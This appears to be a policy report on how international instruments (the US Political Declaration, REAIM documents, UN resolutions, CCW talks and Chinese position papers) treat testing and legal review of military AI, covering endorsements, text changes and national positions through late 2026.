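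In a typical review, lawyers first establish how the weapon works and how the armed forces intend to use it. They then check whether a treaty specifically bans it, as treaties ban blinding lasers and chemical weapons. If none does, they apply general rules, checking such things as whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether troops can aim it at a particular military target and limit its effects. They can approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it with conditions, such as using it only away from towns.

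Lawyers reviewing a rifle can find much of the evidence in the design of the gun and its ammunition, and the soldier who fires it has to tell combatants from civilians. With the drone, a recognition model helps make that distinction, so the lawyers have to rely on test results. If the nine wrong flags in the earlier example were tractors filmed at dusk, the lawyers might approve the system for use in full daylight. If they were ambulances, the lawyers might refuse approval until the developers had retrained it.

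International law sets no permitted error rate, so the lawyers have to judge what rate is acceptable. They also need the field trial results to see whether the officer is an effective check on the software. A state that cuts its tests short therefore also weakens its legal review, even if its lawyers do everything properly.

Article 36 covers weapons, means and methods of warfare. This clearly includes an armed drone but not payroll software, and lawyers can argue about whether it includes software that only proposes targets. Measure B avoids this argument because it applies to all military AI, although it asks for less.

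The other difficulty is that software changes after the lawyers have approved it. The UN disarmament office's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025* records that states regard Article 36 reviews as applying to AI and that they mentioned follow-up reviews. These are the legal equivalent of re-testing and are just as hard to keep up to date. If developers update a model every month and each review takes three months, the lawyers will always be approving a version that is no longer in use. The summary also warns that perceived competition may push militaries to field systems faster than testing and governance can follow.

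### Where the wording came from

Most of the Declaration's language on testing comes from the Pentagon, which adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, lists them as responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability and governability. Under the reliability principle, the Pentagon's AI was already supposed to have explicit, well-defined uses and to undergo testing and assurance within those uses throughout its life. Measures H and I repeat this almost word for word, with "appropriate and rigorous" added. Measure F corresponds to traceability and measure J to governability. Steene and Jenks confirm that measure D, on minimising unintended bias, comes from the equity principle.

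NATO had also adopted principles very similar to the Pentagon's, so many of the European states that later endorsed the Declaration were agreeing to something they had already accepted. Endorsement probably made the most difference, at least on paper, for states that had no such policy.

Measure C has a parallel in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. The directive is meant to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. The 2023 version required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also required realistic testing, with more tests after changes to the system. Senior officials had to review an autonomous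 weapon before formal development began and again before fielding.

The directive was much stricter than measure C. An American programme manager who skipped one of these reviews would have disobeyed an order, while a state that neglects measure C faces embarrassment at most. But the directive applied only to autonomy in weapons, whereas measure C extends to any high-consequence use of AI. The directive also exempted some weapons from senior review, including those that attack only targets an operator has selected. That exemption would probably cover the drone in the example if it carried its own missiles.

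The deputy secretary of defense could also waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. A waiver like this is hard to avoid, as the example of the base under nightly attack showed, but it lets officials bypass the senior reviews without withdrawing the directive.

### How the text changed in 2023

The United States issued the first version on its own. The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) appeared on 16 February, during the summit in The Hague. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduced its twelve points. No other country publicly joined, and American diplomats spent the following months negotiating a version that others would accept. The main differences that bear on testing and review, along with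 two other deletions, are these:

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Life cycle | Measures apply "across the life cycle" | Measures apply "at relevant stages throughout the life cycle" |
| Legal review | "Effective steps, such as legal reviews" | "Appropriate steps, such as legal reviews" |
| Senior oversight | Covers "all" high-consequence military AI | "All" removed; "effectively and appropriately" added |
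| Human judgement | Part of "appropriate care" | No longer mentioned under "appropriate care" |
| Records | "Auditable" | "Transparent to and auditable by" the state's own relevant defence personnel |
| Testing | "Appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" | Unchanged |
| Self-learning systems | "A monitoring process" | "Processes such as monitoring" |
| Deactivation | Built into the design of military AI | One example of an appropriate safeguard |
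| Nuclear weapons | Human control over actions critical to decisions on their use | Removed |
| Exports | States discuss how to apply the practices to exports | Removed |

Most of these changes loosened the text, though Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, regards most of the edits as minor. He considers the new transparency requirement in measure F a firmer commitment than auditability alone, but the same edit specified whose personnel should have access, which made the measure less useful to anyone abroad. Depp also welcomes a new reference in measure G to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. He has a good case, because the officer who approves every box shows this bias. He is mistaken that the states dropped their pledge to keep discussing implementation. They moved it to the commitments at the end.

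The central phrase on testing did not change during nine months of negotiation. Governments may have kept it because they agreed that testing is good, or because the wording was loose enough to require nothing new of them. The second explanation is more plausible because a more specific demand on engineers was weakened over the same period. The February text said that military AI should have the ability to disengage or deactivate, but the November text mentioned this only as an example.

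The most prominent deletion was the nuclear provision. Depp says it was dropped because many signatories thought that agreeing to limits on nuclear weapons would legitimise the weapons themselves. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), give the same reason but cite Depp for it, so they do not independently confirm it. The United States kept human control as its own nuclear policy and raised the idea with China, which led to the Lima statement a year later.

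### Endorsements, working groups and suspension

The revised text attracted the support the first had lacked. When Vice President Kamala Harris announced it on 1 November 2023, 32 states had endorsed it by Steene and Jenks's count, or 31 by Depp's. On 13 November the State Department announced that 45 countries had joined the United States. China was "notably absent", Amber Wang reported in the South China Morning Post, and Russia has not endorsed the text either. Vergun reported a total of 47 later that month. The total had reached 54 by March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), a law firm's summary, and 58 at the end of that year, according to Palayer and Bruun.

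When Depp wrote in March 2024, more than half of the signatories were European, but they also included Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic. Norway and the Philippines had not yet signed, and he urged Washington to approach both because American forces may want to operate autonomous systems alongside theirs. India, Pakistan and Israel, all nuclear-armed, had not signed either. The total of 58 endorsers is respectable for a text meant to spread good practice, but it does not include the rivals the United States fears most.

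American officials sometimes presented this as an advantage. When Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced that almost 60 nations had endorsed the Declaration, she said that shared values "set us apart from our strategic competitors", according to the U.S. Department of Defense. That is reasonable to say to allies, but in a stag hunt, a country that expects its competitor to take less care has a reason to cut corners too.

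Opinions of the text varied widely. Gizmodo headlined its article on the February version *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI*. An official of Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called that version "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and accused Washington of trying to undermine the treaty. This complaint is mainly that the Declaration might displace a treaty. But a treaty on autonomous weapons would not by itself settle how much testing is needed for software for logistics planning or decision support, both of which the Declaration covers. The charge of vagueness is harder to answer, and the November edits made the text vaguer.

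Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, called the November version "incredibly significant" in CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*. She thought it could be a practical route to binding international norms on how countries develop, test and deploy military AI. Depp broadly supported it but cautioned that talking only to countries that already agree does little to change behaviour. Steene and Jenks described the text as "only a first step".

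Much of the defence therefore rested on what the endorsing states did next, and they began quickly. The first plenary meeting, on 19 and 20 March 2024, drew 161 representatives of 60 countries, in person or online, according to the University of Maryland's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI*. Officials told Breaking Defense that 46 of the countries had endorsed the Declaration and 14 came as observers (*US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*, 2024). Madeline Mortelmans, a senior Pentagon official, said it was important that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper", and that the work was meant to help states meet its standards.

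The participants formed three working groups. The United States and Bahrain led the group on assurance, which covered measures H, I and J. Canada and Portugal led the group on accountability, which covered training, documentation and appropriate care, and Austria led the group on oversight, which included legal reviews. According to Palayer and Bruun, the groups' tasks included exchanging technical knowledge, sharing good practice and developing technical standards. This gave them a chance to define "appropriate and rigorous". Matthew Kuan Johnson, who designed the Pentagon's online toolkit for responsible AI and presented it at the plenary, said afterwards that the question was how to turn high-level principles into benchmarks, tests and metrics that a state could use to show it was following those principles.

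The assurance group did not publicly answer that question, and it appears to have published no standard, test method or report. Some of its work may have been done in private, since officials saw private talks between governments as one of the attractions of the process. Such talks can help allies improve their testing, and a small state with no test range of its own may have learned a good deal from them, but they cannot reassure a rival that did not take part.

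A State Department official told Breaking Defense that the plan was for the full group to meet every year, with smaller groups reporting back to it. In October 2024 the endorsing states held an event at the United Nations on putting the measures into practice (UN Web TV, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*). A second plenary was due in 2025, but the next edition of the SIPRI chapter, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), records no such meeting in its review of that year. It mentions the Declaration only as one of the initiatives listed in a UN report.

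In July 2026, Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reported that the United States "has suspended its efforts" on the Declaration despite considerable support among like-minded states. The article gives no date or official explanation for the suspension. Suspending diplomatic work does not withdraw an endorsement, so the American promise to implement the measures may formally still stand. The Declaration also lets endorsing states refine its measures or add new ones, so the others could take up the work on testing without the United States. They would lose the government that wrote the text and led the assurance group. American officials had chosen that group because they thought testing was the area where they had the most to teach.

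## What have the REAIM summits and the UN talks added?

While the United States gathered endorsements for the Declaration, the Netherlands and South Korea set up their own forum, the REAIM summits, for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Each of the three summits so far has ended with a political commitment that states could endorse. The two countries also raised military AI at the UN General Assembly. Separate, older UN talks in Geneva deal only with autonomous weapons.

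### Three documents on testing

The first REAIM document, the Call to Action, appeared on 16 February 2023, the same day as the first version of the Declaration. Its endorsers acknowledged that a military may fall behind if it adopts AI too late, and may do unintended harm if it adopts it too early, without enough research, testing and assurance. The commander of the base under nightly attack faces this choice, but the Call to Action gives no guidance on how much testing is enough.

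States that endorsed the Blueprint for Action, issued in Seoul in September 2024, undertook to keep discussing measures such as testing and evaluation protocols, verification and validation, and national oversight. They also encouraged one another to develop legal review procedures. A state could keep much of this promise just by attending discussions.

The REAIM summit at A Coruña in February 2026 then produced the Pathways to Action. The endorsing states write that "the time has come" to put the earlier principles into practice, and much of the document concerns what defence ministries should do at home.

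| Document | On testing | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, February 2023 | Warns against adopting AI without enough testing | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | Lists testing protocols among measures to discuss | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, February 2026 | Invites states to put testing requirements into policy and procurement | 35 at the summit, 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

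### What the Pathways to Action asks for

Paragraph 15 invites states to "promote robust testing, evaluation, validation and verification" and to write requirements for this work into their policies, doctrines and procurement processes. The work should include qualification or certification against set requirements where appropriate. States should also tie each system to the defined use cases for which they have tested and validated it.

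Procurement is probably the most useful addition. Under Measure I of the Declaration, states should test, but the measure doesn't specify which part of a defence ministry should apply the rule. Suppose the contract for the drone in the earlier example withholds the final payment until a laboratory certifies the recognition model. The contractor then has a reason to finish the tests, even after a neighbour unveils a similar drone. Certification also leaves a signed document that auditors can look for later. The link to use cases adds less, because measures H and I already tie testing to a system's stated uses.

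Paragraph 15 is looser than the Declaration, however, on how much testing is enough. It calls for requirements "proportionate to intended benefits and risks". Under the Declaration, the government that cut its own standard from 3,000 clean runs to 1,000 would have to argue that the lower number was still "appropriate". Under paragraph 15, it could say that the drone became more valuable when a neighbour unveiled one, and that it had adjusted the requirement in proportion. Counting benefits makes sense when deciding how hard to test a spare-parts planner, but the same wording lets a state under pressure present corner-cutting as reasonable.

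Under paragraph 14, states should consider assessing a system's legal, humanitarian and operational risks before they deploy it, and should update the assessment as the system, its surroundings and the threat change. The drone's assessment would need updating after the first snowfall, and again if the enemy introduced new decoys. Because states need only "consider" an assessment, a ministry that thought about one and decided against it has arguably complied. Paragraph 13 calls for relevant personnel to take part in development and testing, which could reveal problems such as the officer who approves every box within two seconds.

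Paragraph 16 of the Pathways to Action is firmer on legal reviews than Measure B of the Declaration, which offered them as one example of an appropriate step. Paragraph 16 invites states to conduct the reviews, without offering an alternative. But the reviews need only be consistent with each state's existing legal obligations and national procedures, so a state outside Additional Protocol I takes on little new. The paragraph also covers only "weapons, means, and methods of warfare enabled by AI", which revives the argument about whether software that only proposes targets needs a review.

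Paragraph 18 recommends that states keep audit trails and documentation throughout a system's life, with mechanisms for reporting incidents and recording lessons. Such records could show an inquiry into corner-cutting who shortened a test programme and why. The paragraph does not name a recipient for incident reports, but it is among the national-level recommendations, so presumably the reports would go to each state's own authorities.

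Paragraph 11, the most unusual passage, asks states to advance the field of AI assurance while anticipating that AI capabilities may "outpace assurance methods". It mentions artificial general intelligence and even superintelligence, meaning systems that match or far exceed human abilities across most tasks. The drone's model does one task, and its testers can at least list the conditions in which it must work. A general-purpose model that helps plan a campaign might do things that nobody thought to test, and testers can't use the rule of three if they don't know which failures to count. A state with no rival could wait for better methods, but the paragraph does not ask states to do this, and a state with a rival would find it hard.

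Paragraph 23 lists voluntary confidence-building measures between states. States could share information on their policies, oversight arrangements and methods for legal review and risk assessment, where this is consistent with national security. They could also explore visits to one another's facilities or centres of excellence, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. The list does not mention test results or test methods by name, though a government could include them under "frameworks" or "guidelines". A rival would probably learn more from a visit to a test range than from an exchange of policy papers, since the visit would at least show that the range exists and is in use.

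Each of these paragraphs opens with the same wording, in which the endorsing states "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to do what follows. The Pathways to Action is therefore a weaker commitment to testing than the Declaration, although it covers testing in more detail.

### Why fewer states endorsed it

Only 35 of the 85 states at the summit endorsed the text on 5 February, The Straits Times reported. The total had reached 40 by 26 February, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies. By July, Spain's government listed 45 endorsing states on *A Coruña Declaration*, a page of Spain's Foreign Ministry. (The title is Spain's own and has nothing to do with the US-led Declaration.)

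Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. Several delegates instead cited tense relations between the United States and its European allies, saying some countries hesitated to join any common text while they were unsure where those relations were heading. RSIS points to the dispute over a possible American annexation of Greenland, disagreements over Ukraine and technology companies, and the summit's postponement from the second half of 2025, which weakened its momentum.

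The drop in endorsements between Seoul and A Coruña probably had two causes, a more specific text and the change of government in Washington, but the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. The Blueprint for Action was more specific than the Call to Action and drew more endorsements, even though it lost China. The government in Washington was the biggest change between Seoul and A Coruña, and a vaguer text might have lost the same countries. If detail drives states away, any future text that defines "robust" testing will lose endorsements, but if the trouble was mostly diplomatic, a later summit could keep the detail and regain them.

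Neither account reports an official American reason for staying out. The decision fits the Pentagon's new emphasis on speed, announced a month earlier, and US hostility at the UN to international rules on AI. But Just Security observes that the United States has not rejected the summits in the way it has rejected a UN role. China also stayed out, making the text the first REAIM document without the support of either superpower.

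Some observers suggested that states were shifting their attention to the UN. RSIS calls this misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions and meant them to complement the summits. Despite the sponsors' intentions, a foreign ministry with a small staff might have decided that one process was enough.

Several states on Spain's list endorsed the text even though a rival did not. Pakistan endorsed it without India, Armenia without Azerbaijan, South Korea without North Korea, and Ukraine without Russia, which the organisers did not invite to the summits because of its invasion. Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, did not endorse the text, but fear of Russia alone does not explain who stayed out, because Finland and Norway also border Russia and both endorsed it.

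In most of these pairs, only one side has made the promise, and it has no more reason than before to expect careful testing from the other. The main exception is Greece and Türkiye, which both endorsed. They are NATO allies but have a long history of confrontations in the Aegean. If they acted on paragraph 23, they could exchange visits and review methods.

Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that fast progress in Russia and China made it urgent both to develop military AI and to work on its responsible use. He said the two "go hand-in-hand", but they conflict when testing delays a system that commanders want now.

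### The Global Commission

The report *Responsible by Design* gave states expert advice before they met at A Coruña. The Global Commission on REAIM, a body of specialists that the Dutch government announced at the first summit, published it in September 2025. According to RSIS, the first of its three guiding principles is that international law applies. The second calls for systematic and structured design, development and testing throughout a system's life, and the third for supporting the people involved so that they can exercise informed human agency.

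The report also made five core recommendations. Two were that states should anchor military AI in ethical principles and international law, and that they should adopt national policies guaranteeing human responsibility throughout a system's life. RSIS finds both in the Pathways to Action, the second partly in the paragraph on testing. It finds no trace of the other three: a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent mechanism for dialogue, and a centralised network of experts to spread knowledge.

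RSIS is slightly too harsh about the last of these. Paragraph 24 does mention regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts, which amount to a looser version of the network. But the text has no substitute for the permanent dialogue. That matters for testing, because somebody has to work out what "robust" means for a targeting model as opposed to a logistics planner, and revise the answer as the technology changes. The assurance group under the Declaration could have done this until the United States suspended the group's work. A permanent body of states and engineers could also have done it, but RSIS thinks governments avoided creating one because new bodies need money and staff.

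Some practical work goes on around the summits. At A Coruña, UNIDIR (2026) presented the results of its regional consultations, including data on how highly states prioritise assurance when they buy different kinds of military AI. It also launched a voluntary framework with the UN human rights office for companies that supply armed forces. The framework covers procurement and partnerships with governments, and its collaborators included Microsoft and the American arm of Hitachi. Much of the testing described earlier takes place inside companies, so guidance for them could change more than further text addressed to diplomats, if the companies follow it.

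In February it was unclear whether there would be another summit. RSIS argued that a fourth should shift its focus from outcome documents to implementation. In June Kenya announced that it would host one in Nairobi in April 2027.

### The General Assembly

The UN resolutions reached far more states than the summits and asked much less of them. The first, resolution 79/239, passed the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, in late 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against it. It called on states to voluntarily share knowledge with developing countries and asked the secretary-general to report on governments' views about military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons, according to *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, a UN press release.

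The General Assembly then adopted Resolution 80/58 in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. Under the resolution, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, states would meet for three days in 2026 to discuss the secretary-general's report, proposals for norms and possible next steps. Voting for a three-day meeting commits a government to little, so the result does not show that 167 governments would accept limits on their own weapons.

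The United States voted for the 2024 resolution but against the new one in 2025, telling the Assembly that it "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" of global governance, as Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported. According to Just Security, Washington regards letting the UN determine the future of AI as a gross violation of national sovereignty. Washington could object to the forum and any rules it might produce while still testing its own systems thoroughly. Russia also voted no, but for different reasons, and has kept taking part.

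The meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The United States did not attend (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). Russia attended and submitted a working paper, in which it said it could accept a permanent dialogue on military AI if all decisions needed consensus and all the big powers took part. It also called the REAIM process "destructive". China attended and supported a new UN process.

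*Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, by Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, reports that participants covered the whole life cycle of military AI in thirteen sessions, with only one hour for existing and emerging proposals for norms. In that hour, a speaker from UNIDIR argued that states should build on the standards they have already developed for civilian AI. This is sound advice for testing, because much of the statistics is the same, though civilian standards rarely assume an enemy trying to make the system fail. Joris and colleagues also complain that the official sessions largely ignored the companies that build and maintain the systems.

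Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, but they did not agree on any of them. Klare writes that Russia's representative adamantly opposed binding measures. Most states wanted a continuing UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which every member state may join. Several wanted it to address specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. Such a group could write the guidance on testing that the other forums have left out.

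The timing made a quick decision harder. The First Committee met in October 2026, a month before the participating states were to decide the future of the autonomous weapons talks, and many governments wanted to see that result first. Russia had proposed holding the discussions in the UN Disarmament Commission instead, which includes all UN members and works by consensus. American objections had already prevented that commission from meeting formally in 2026, so Just Security suspects Russia of some mischief in proposing it.

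At the October debate, the United States repeated that the UN was the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. Pakistan warned that armed forces were already using AI to identify targets. PressAfrik mentions no decision to create the working group that most states had wanted in June, and says supporters of regulation were looking ahead to the Nairobi summit.

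### The talks on autonomous weapons

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts particular arms, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. In 2016 its parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group's Dutch chair told diplomats preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted a report on 4 September 2026. The report lists elements that a future agreement could contain but does not settle whether the agreement would be binding.

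The group works by consensus, so the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel, which all belong to the convention, could each have blocked the report, but none did. The report is therefore the closest these rivals have come to all accepting a text on reviewing and understanding AI weapons before use, even if only as a basis for further talks.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, calls on states to make sure they understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects, partly through testing and evaluation that includes realistic simulations. It also calls on them to conduct legal reviews modelled on Article 36, and encourages them to share review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It sets no failure rate or amount of testing, and does not require an independent tester.

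Under the draft, states should also review any modification that has "a significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. This would spare lawyers a full review of every monthly patch. But someone still has to judge which changes are significant, and retraining a model for snow might look too minor to count. Under another measure, a weapon should not be able to change the main parameters of its mission, for example by learning in real time, without human intervention.

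One of the draft's prohibitions may do more to encourage testing than its passage on testing. It forbids states to use an autonomous weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack, as humanitarian law requires. A commander can hardly anticipate the effects of a machine-learning system without good test data from similar conditions. If states accepted the prohibition as law, a lawyer could argue that using an untested weapon was illegal, regardless of schedule pressure.

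However, the draft covers only systems that identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. That excludes most decision-support systems, as well as the drone in the example if an officer decides on each strike. According to an unofficial, machine-made United Nations transcript, the chair said in September that coverage under the group's final wording depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A drone with a mode for firing on its own would then apparently be covered, even if officers normally approved its targets.

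Campaigners thought the December draft was too weak. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the group in March that weapons reviews were already a legal obligation under Article 36, and that the measures in this part of the draft should become the basis for legal rules. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* recorded that some participants in earlier consultations noted that the draft had lost previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. Losing the word "reliability" directly affects testing, because reliability is what testers measure.

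The final report seems to have moved toward the campaigners' position on legal review. The December draft used "should" in its paragraph on reviews, but in a statement to the group, Türkiye listed that paragraph among those that use "must". Türkiye reads "must" as reflecting only the obligations each state already has, and it has not joined Additional Protocol I. It added that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. Austria, which wants a treaty, complained that a few delegations got important paragraphs deleted at the last minute, so the December wording on testing may not have survived intact.

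The convention's parties then met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with these elements. Early on 21 November they agreed to continue the talks for another two years, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reported. The experts are to elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating binding rules. Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, and the conference settled on a milder verb.

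About 100 countries had backed regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross cited the 163 states that backed a First Committee resolution in October calling for negotiations. But a majority is not enough under this convention, because any single party can block an agreement, as the Associated Press pointed out in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

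Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reported. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the legal advocacy group Lex International, said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Nakamitsu has a point, because the experts were previously asked to formulate elements of an instrument and are now asked to produce one. But Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions on autonomous weapons and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. If Russia still holds that position in 2028, the experts can recommend a binding protocol only if it decides not to object. Even then, the protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

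## Where does China stand on these commitments?

China's government wants international rules for military AI, and it published proposals for them more than a year before the United States issued the Declaration. Yet it has endorsed only one of the multilateral commitments described so far, the 2023 Call to Action. News reports conflict on whether it did, and some secondary accounts wrongly list China as an endorser of the Declaration too.

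### The record

China endorsed the Call to Action, as RSIS says. The official list of endorsing countries has 57 names, including China and the United States but not Russia (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). The confusion comes from a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in February 2026, which gave the impression that about 60 nations, without China, had endorsed the same "blueprint for action" at both earlier summits. That happened only at the Seoul summit. Reuters had reported this correctly in September 2024, when Lee wrote in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* that China had endorsed the earlier text.

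China promised little by endorsing the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023). The endorsing states commit to working to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions when using military AI, and they see a need to share more lessons about reducing risk. The document's warning about adopting AI too early does not oblige them to test anything.

The mistake about the Declaration probably arose because Washington issued its first version at the same summit and on the same day as the Call to Action. The U.S. State Department (2023) named the endorsing countries that November. Wang reported in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* that China was not one of them.

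China sent a government delegation to the Seoul summit and joined the ministers' discussion, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), but then chose not to support the summit's Blueprint for Action. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports 61 supporters out of more than 90 states represented. China is also missing from the list of states that Spain's Foreign Ministry keeps for the Pathways to Action.

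At the UN, China has been more willing to take part. It voted for the 2025 resolution that set up the June 2026 exchange in Geneva, attended the exchange and supported a new UN process. According to Just Security, it used the exchange to accuse the United States, which was absent, of weak oversight of its AI companies. But China did not support resolution 80/23, on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either voted against that resolution or abstained.

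| Text or meeting | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| The Declaration, November 2023 | Did not endorse | Wrote and endorsed |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | Attended, did not endorse | Endorsed |
| UN resolution 79/239, December 2024 | Did not vote against | Voted for |
| UN resolution 80/58, December 2025 | Voted for | Voted against |
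| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Voted against or abstained | Voted against or abstained |
| Pathways to Action, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN exchange in Geneva, June 2026 | Attended | Did not attend |

### What China proposes instead

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the country's main principles in its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which Chinese diplomats submitted to a conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. China calls on countries to keep improving the "security, reliability and manageability" of AI and to get better at assessing and controlling its security. It says weapons "must be under human control", and countries should try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. It also says countries should regulate military AI by tiers and categories, avoid "the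 premature use of technologies that may cause serious consequences", and make sure that new weapons comply with international humanitarian law. China already has a similar duty under Article 36, though the paper does not mention legal reviews.

Much of this overlaps with measure I of the Declaration, which covers a system's safety, security and effectiveness. An engineer would have to test a system to learn whether it was reliable in the Chinese sense, but the position paper does not use the word "testing" or require a system to be tested for each of its stated uses.

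The state in the earlier example breached measure I by testing its drone only by day. To show that it had also departed from the Chinese paper, a critic would have to argue that the night flights were premature and could have serious consequences. The government could reply that it was still improving the model's reliability. Unlike measure I, the paper also does not cover checking that a model's safety features still work after it updates itself.

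China's wording is arguably firmer than the Declaration's on when a system may be deployed. Under the Declaration's measure I, states should test a system throughout its life, but deployment does not depend on finishing a particular stage. Avoiding "premature use", as the Chinese wording puts it, does mean holding a system back until such a stage is finished, although China does not define when use stops being premature. China also puts more weight than the Declaration does on people being able to stop a weapon.

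China gave more detail on autonomous weapons the following year. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), its diplomats divide these weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they should regulate. They give five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

- It carries a lethal payload.
- It works without human intervention or control throughout its task.
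- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

China suggests that states consider a legal ban on weapons with all five features. It is hard to see why an army would want such a weapon. The ban would not cover a weapon with a working off switch, or the drone in the earlier example, even if it fired on its own, as long as an operator could call it back.

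In China's view, an acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous, but people must be able to use it in a "secure, credible, reliable and manageable" way. China would let each country choose the practical steps according to its "own national situation". The Declaration is nearly as permissive, but it makes testing one of the steps. China also proposes that states use case studies, scenario workshops and exchanges of practice to compare how they reduce risk. Testers could use such meetings to explain their methods without sharing their results.

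China has proposed testing for AI in general. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) includes a call for a testing and assessment system based on levels of AI risk, according to Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. Such a system would suit armed forces well, and Steene and Jenks explain the Declaration's "appropriate" testing in much the same way. But in the initiative's sentence on military AI, in the copy published by its Ministry of Commerce, China asks countries only for a "prudent and responsible attitude" to research, development and use.

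The most recent of these texts is the arms control white paper of November 2025, China's first since 2005. In the version on the Foreign Ministry's website, the government writes that it wants military uses of AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable", with weapons under human control and people taking ultimate responsibility. It also stresses the need for "a quality control system and risk response mechanism". This is the closest the section on military AI comes to testing, since controlling the quality of a recognition model requires running it. The government does not describe the system, and calling for one does not show that the armed forces have it. The government cites its 2021 paper but does not repeat the phrases about premature use and suspension at any time.

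It also states that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", and in the same sentence describes China developing its military AI in line with global trends and its security needs. Most governments could say the same, and saying it would not reassure a rival much about how carefully they test.

### Why has China stayed out?

China does not appear to have published a specific reason for declining the Declaration, the Blueprint or the Pathways, but its general objection is clear enough from the white paper. China wants the UN to play a "pivotal role" in setting rules for new technologies, with more say for developing countries. It complains of "discriminatory and exclusive" rules drawn up by "certain country blocs", which it says cannot replace universal norms or excuse "sanctioning and suppressing other nations". In The Hague in 2023, Chinese representatives had already recommended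 working through the UN, according to South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, although their government endorsed the Call to Action.

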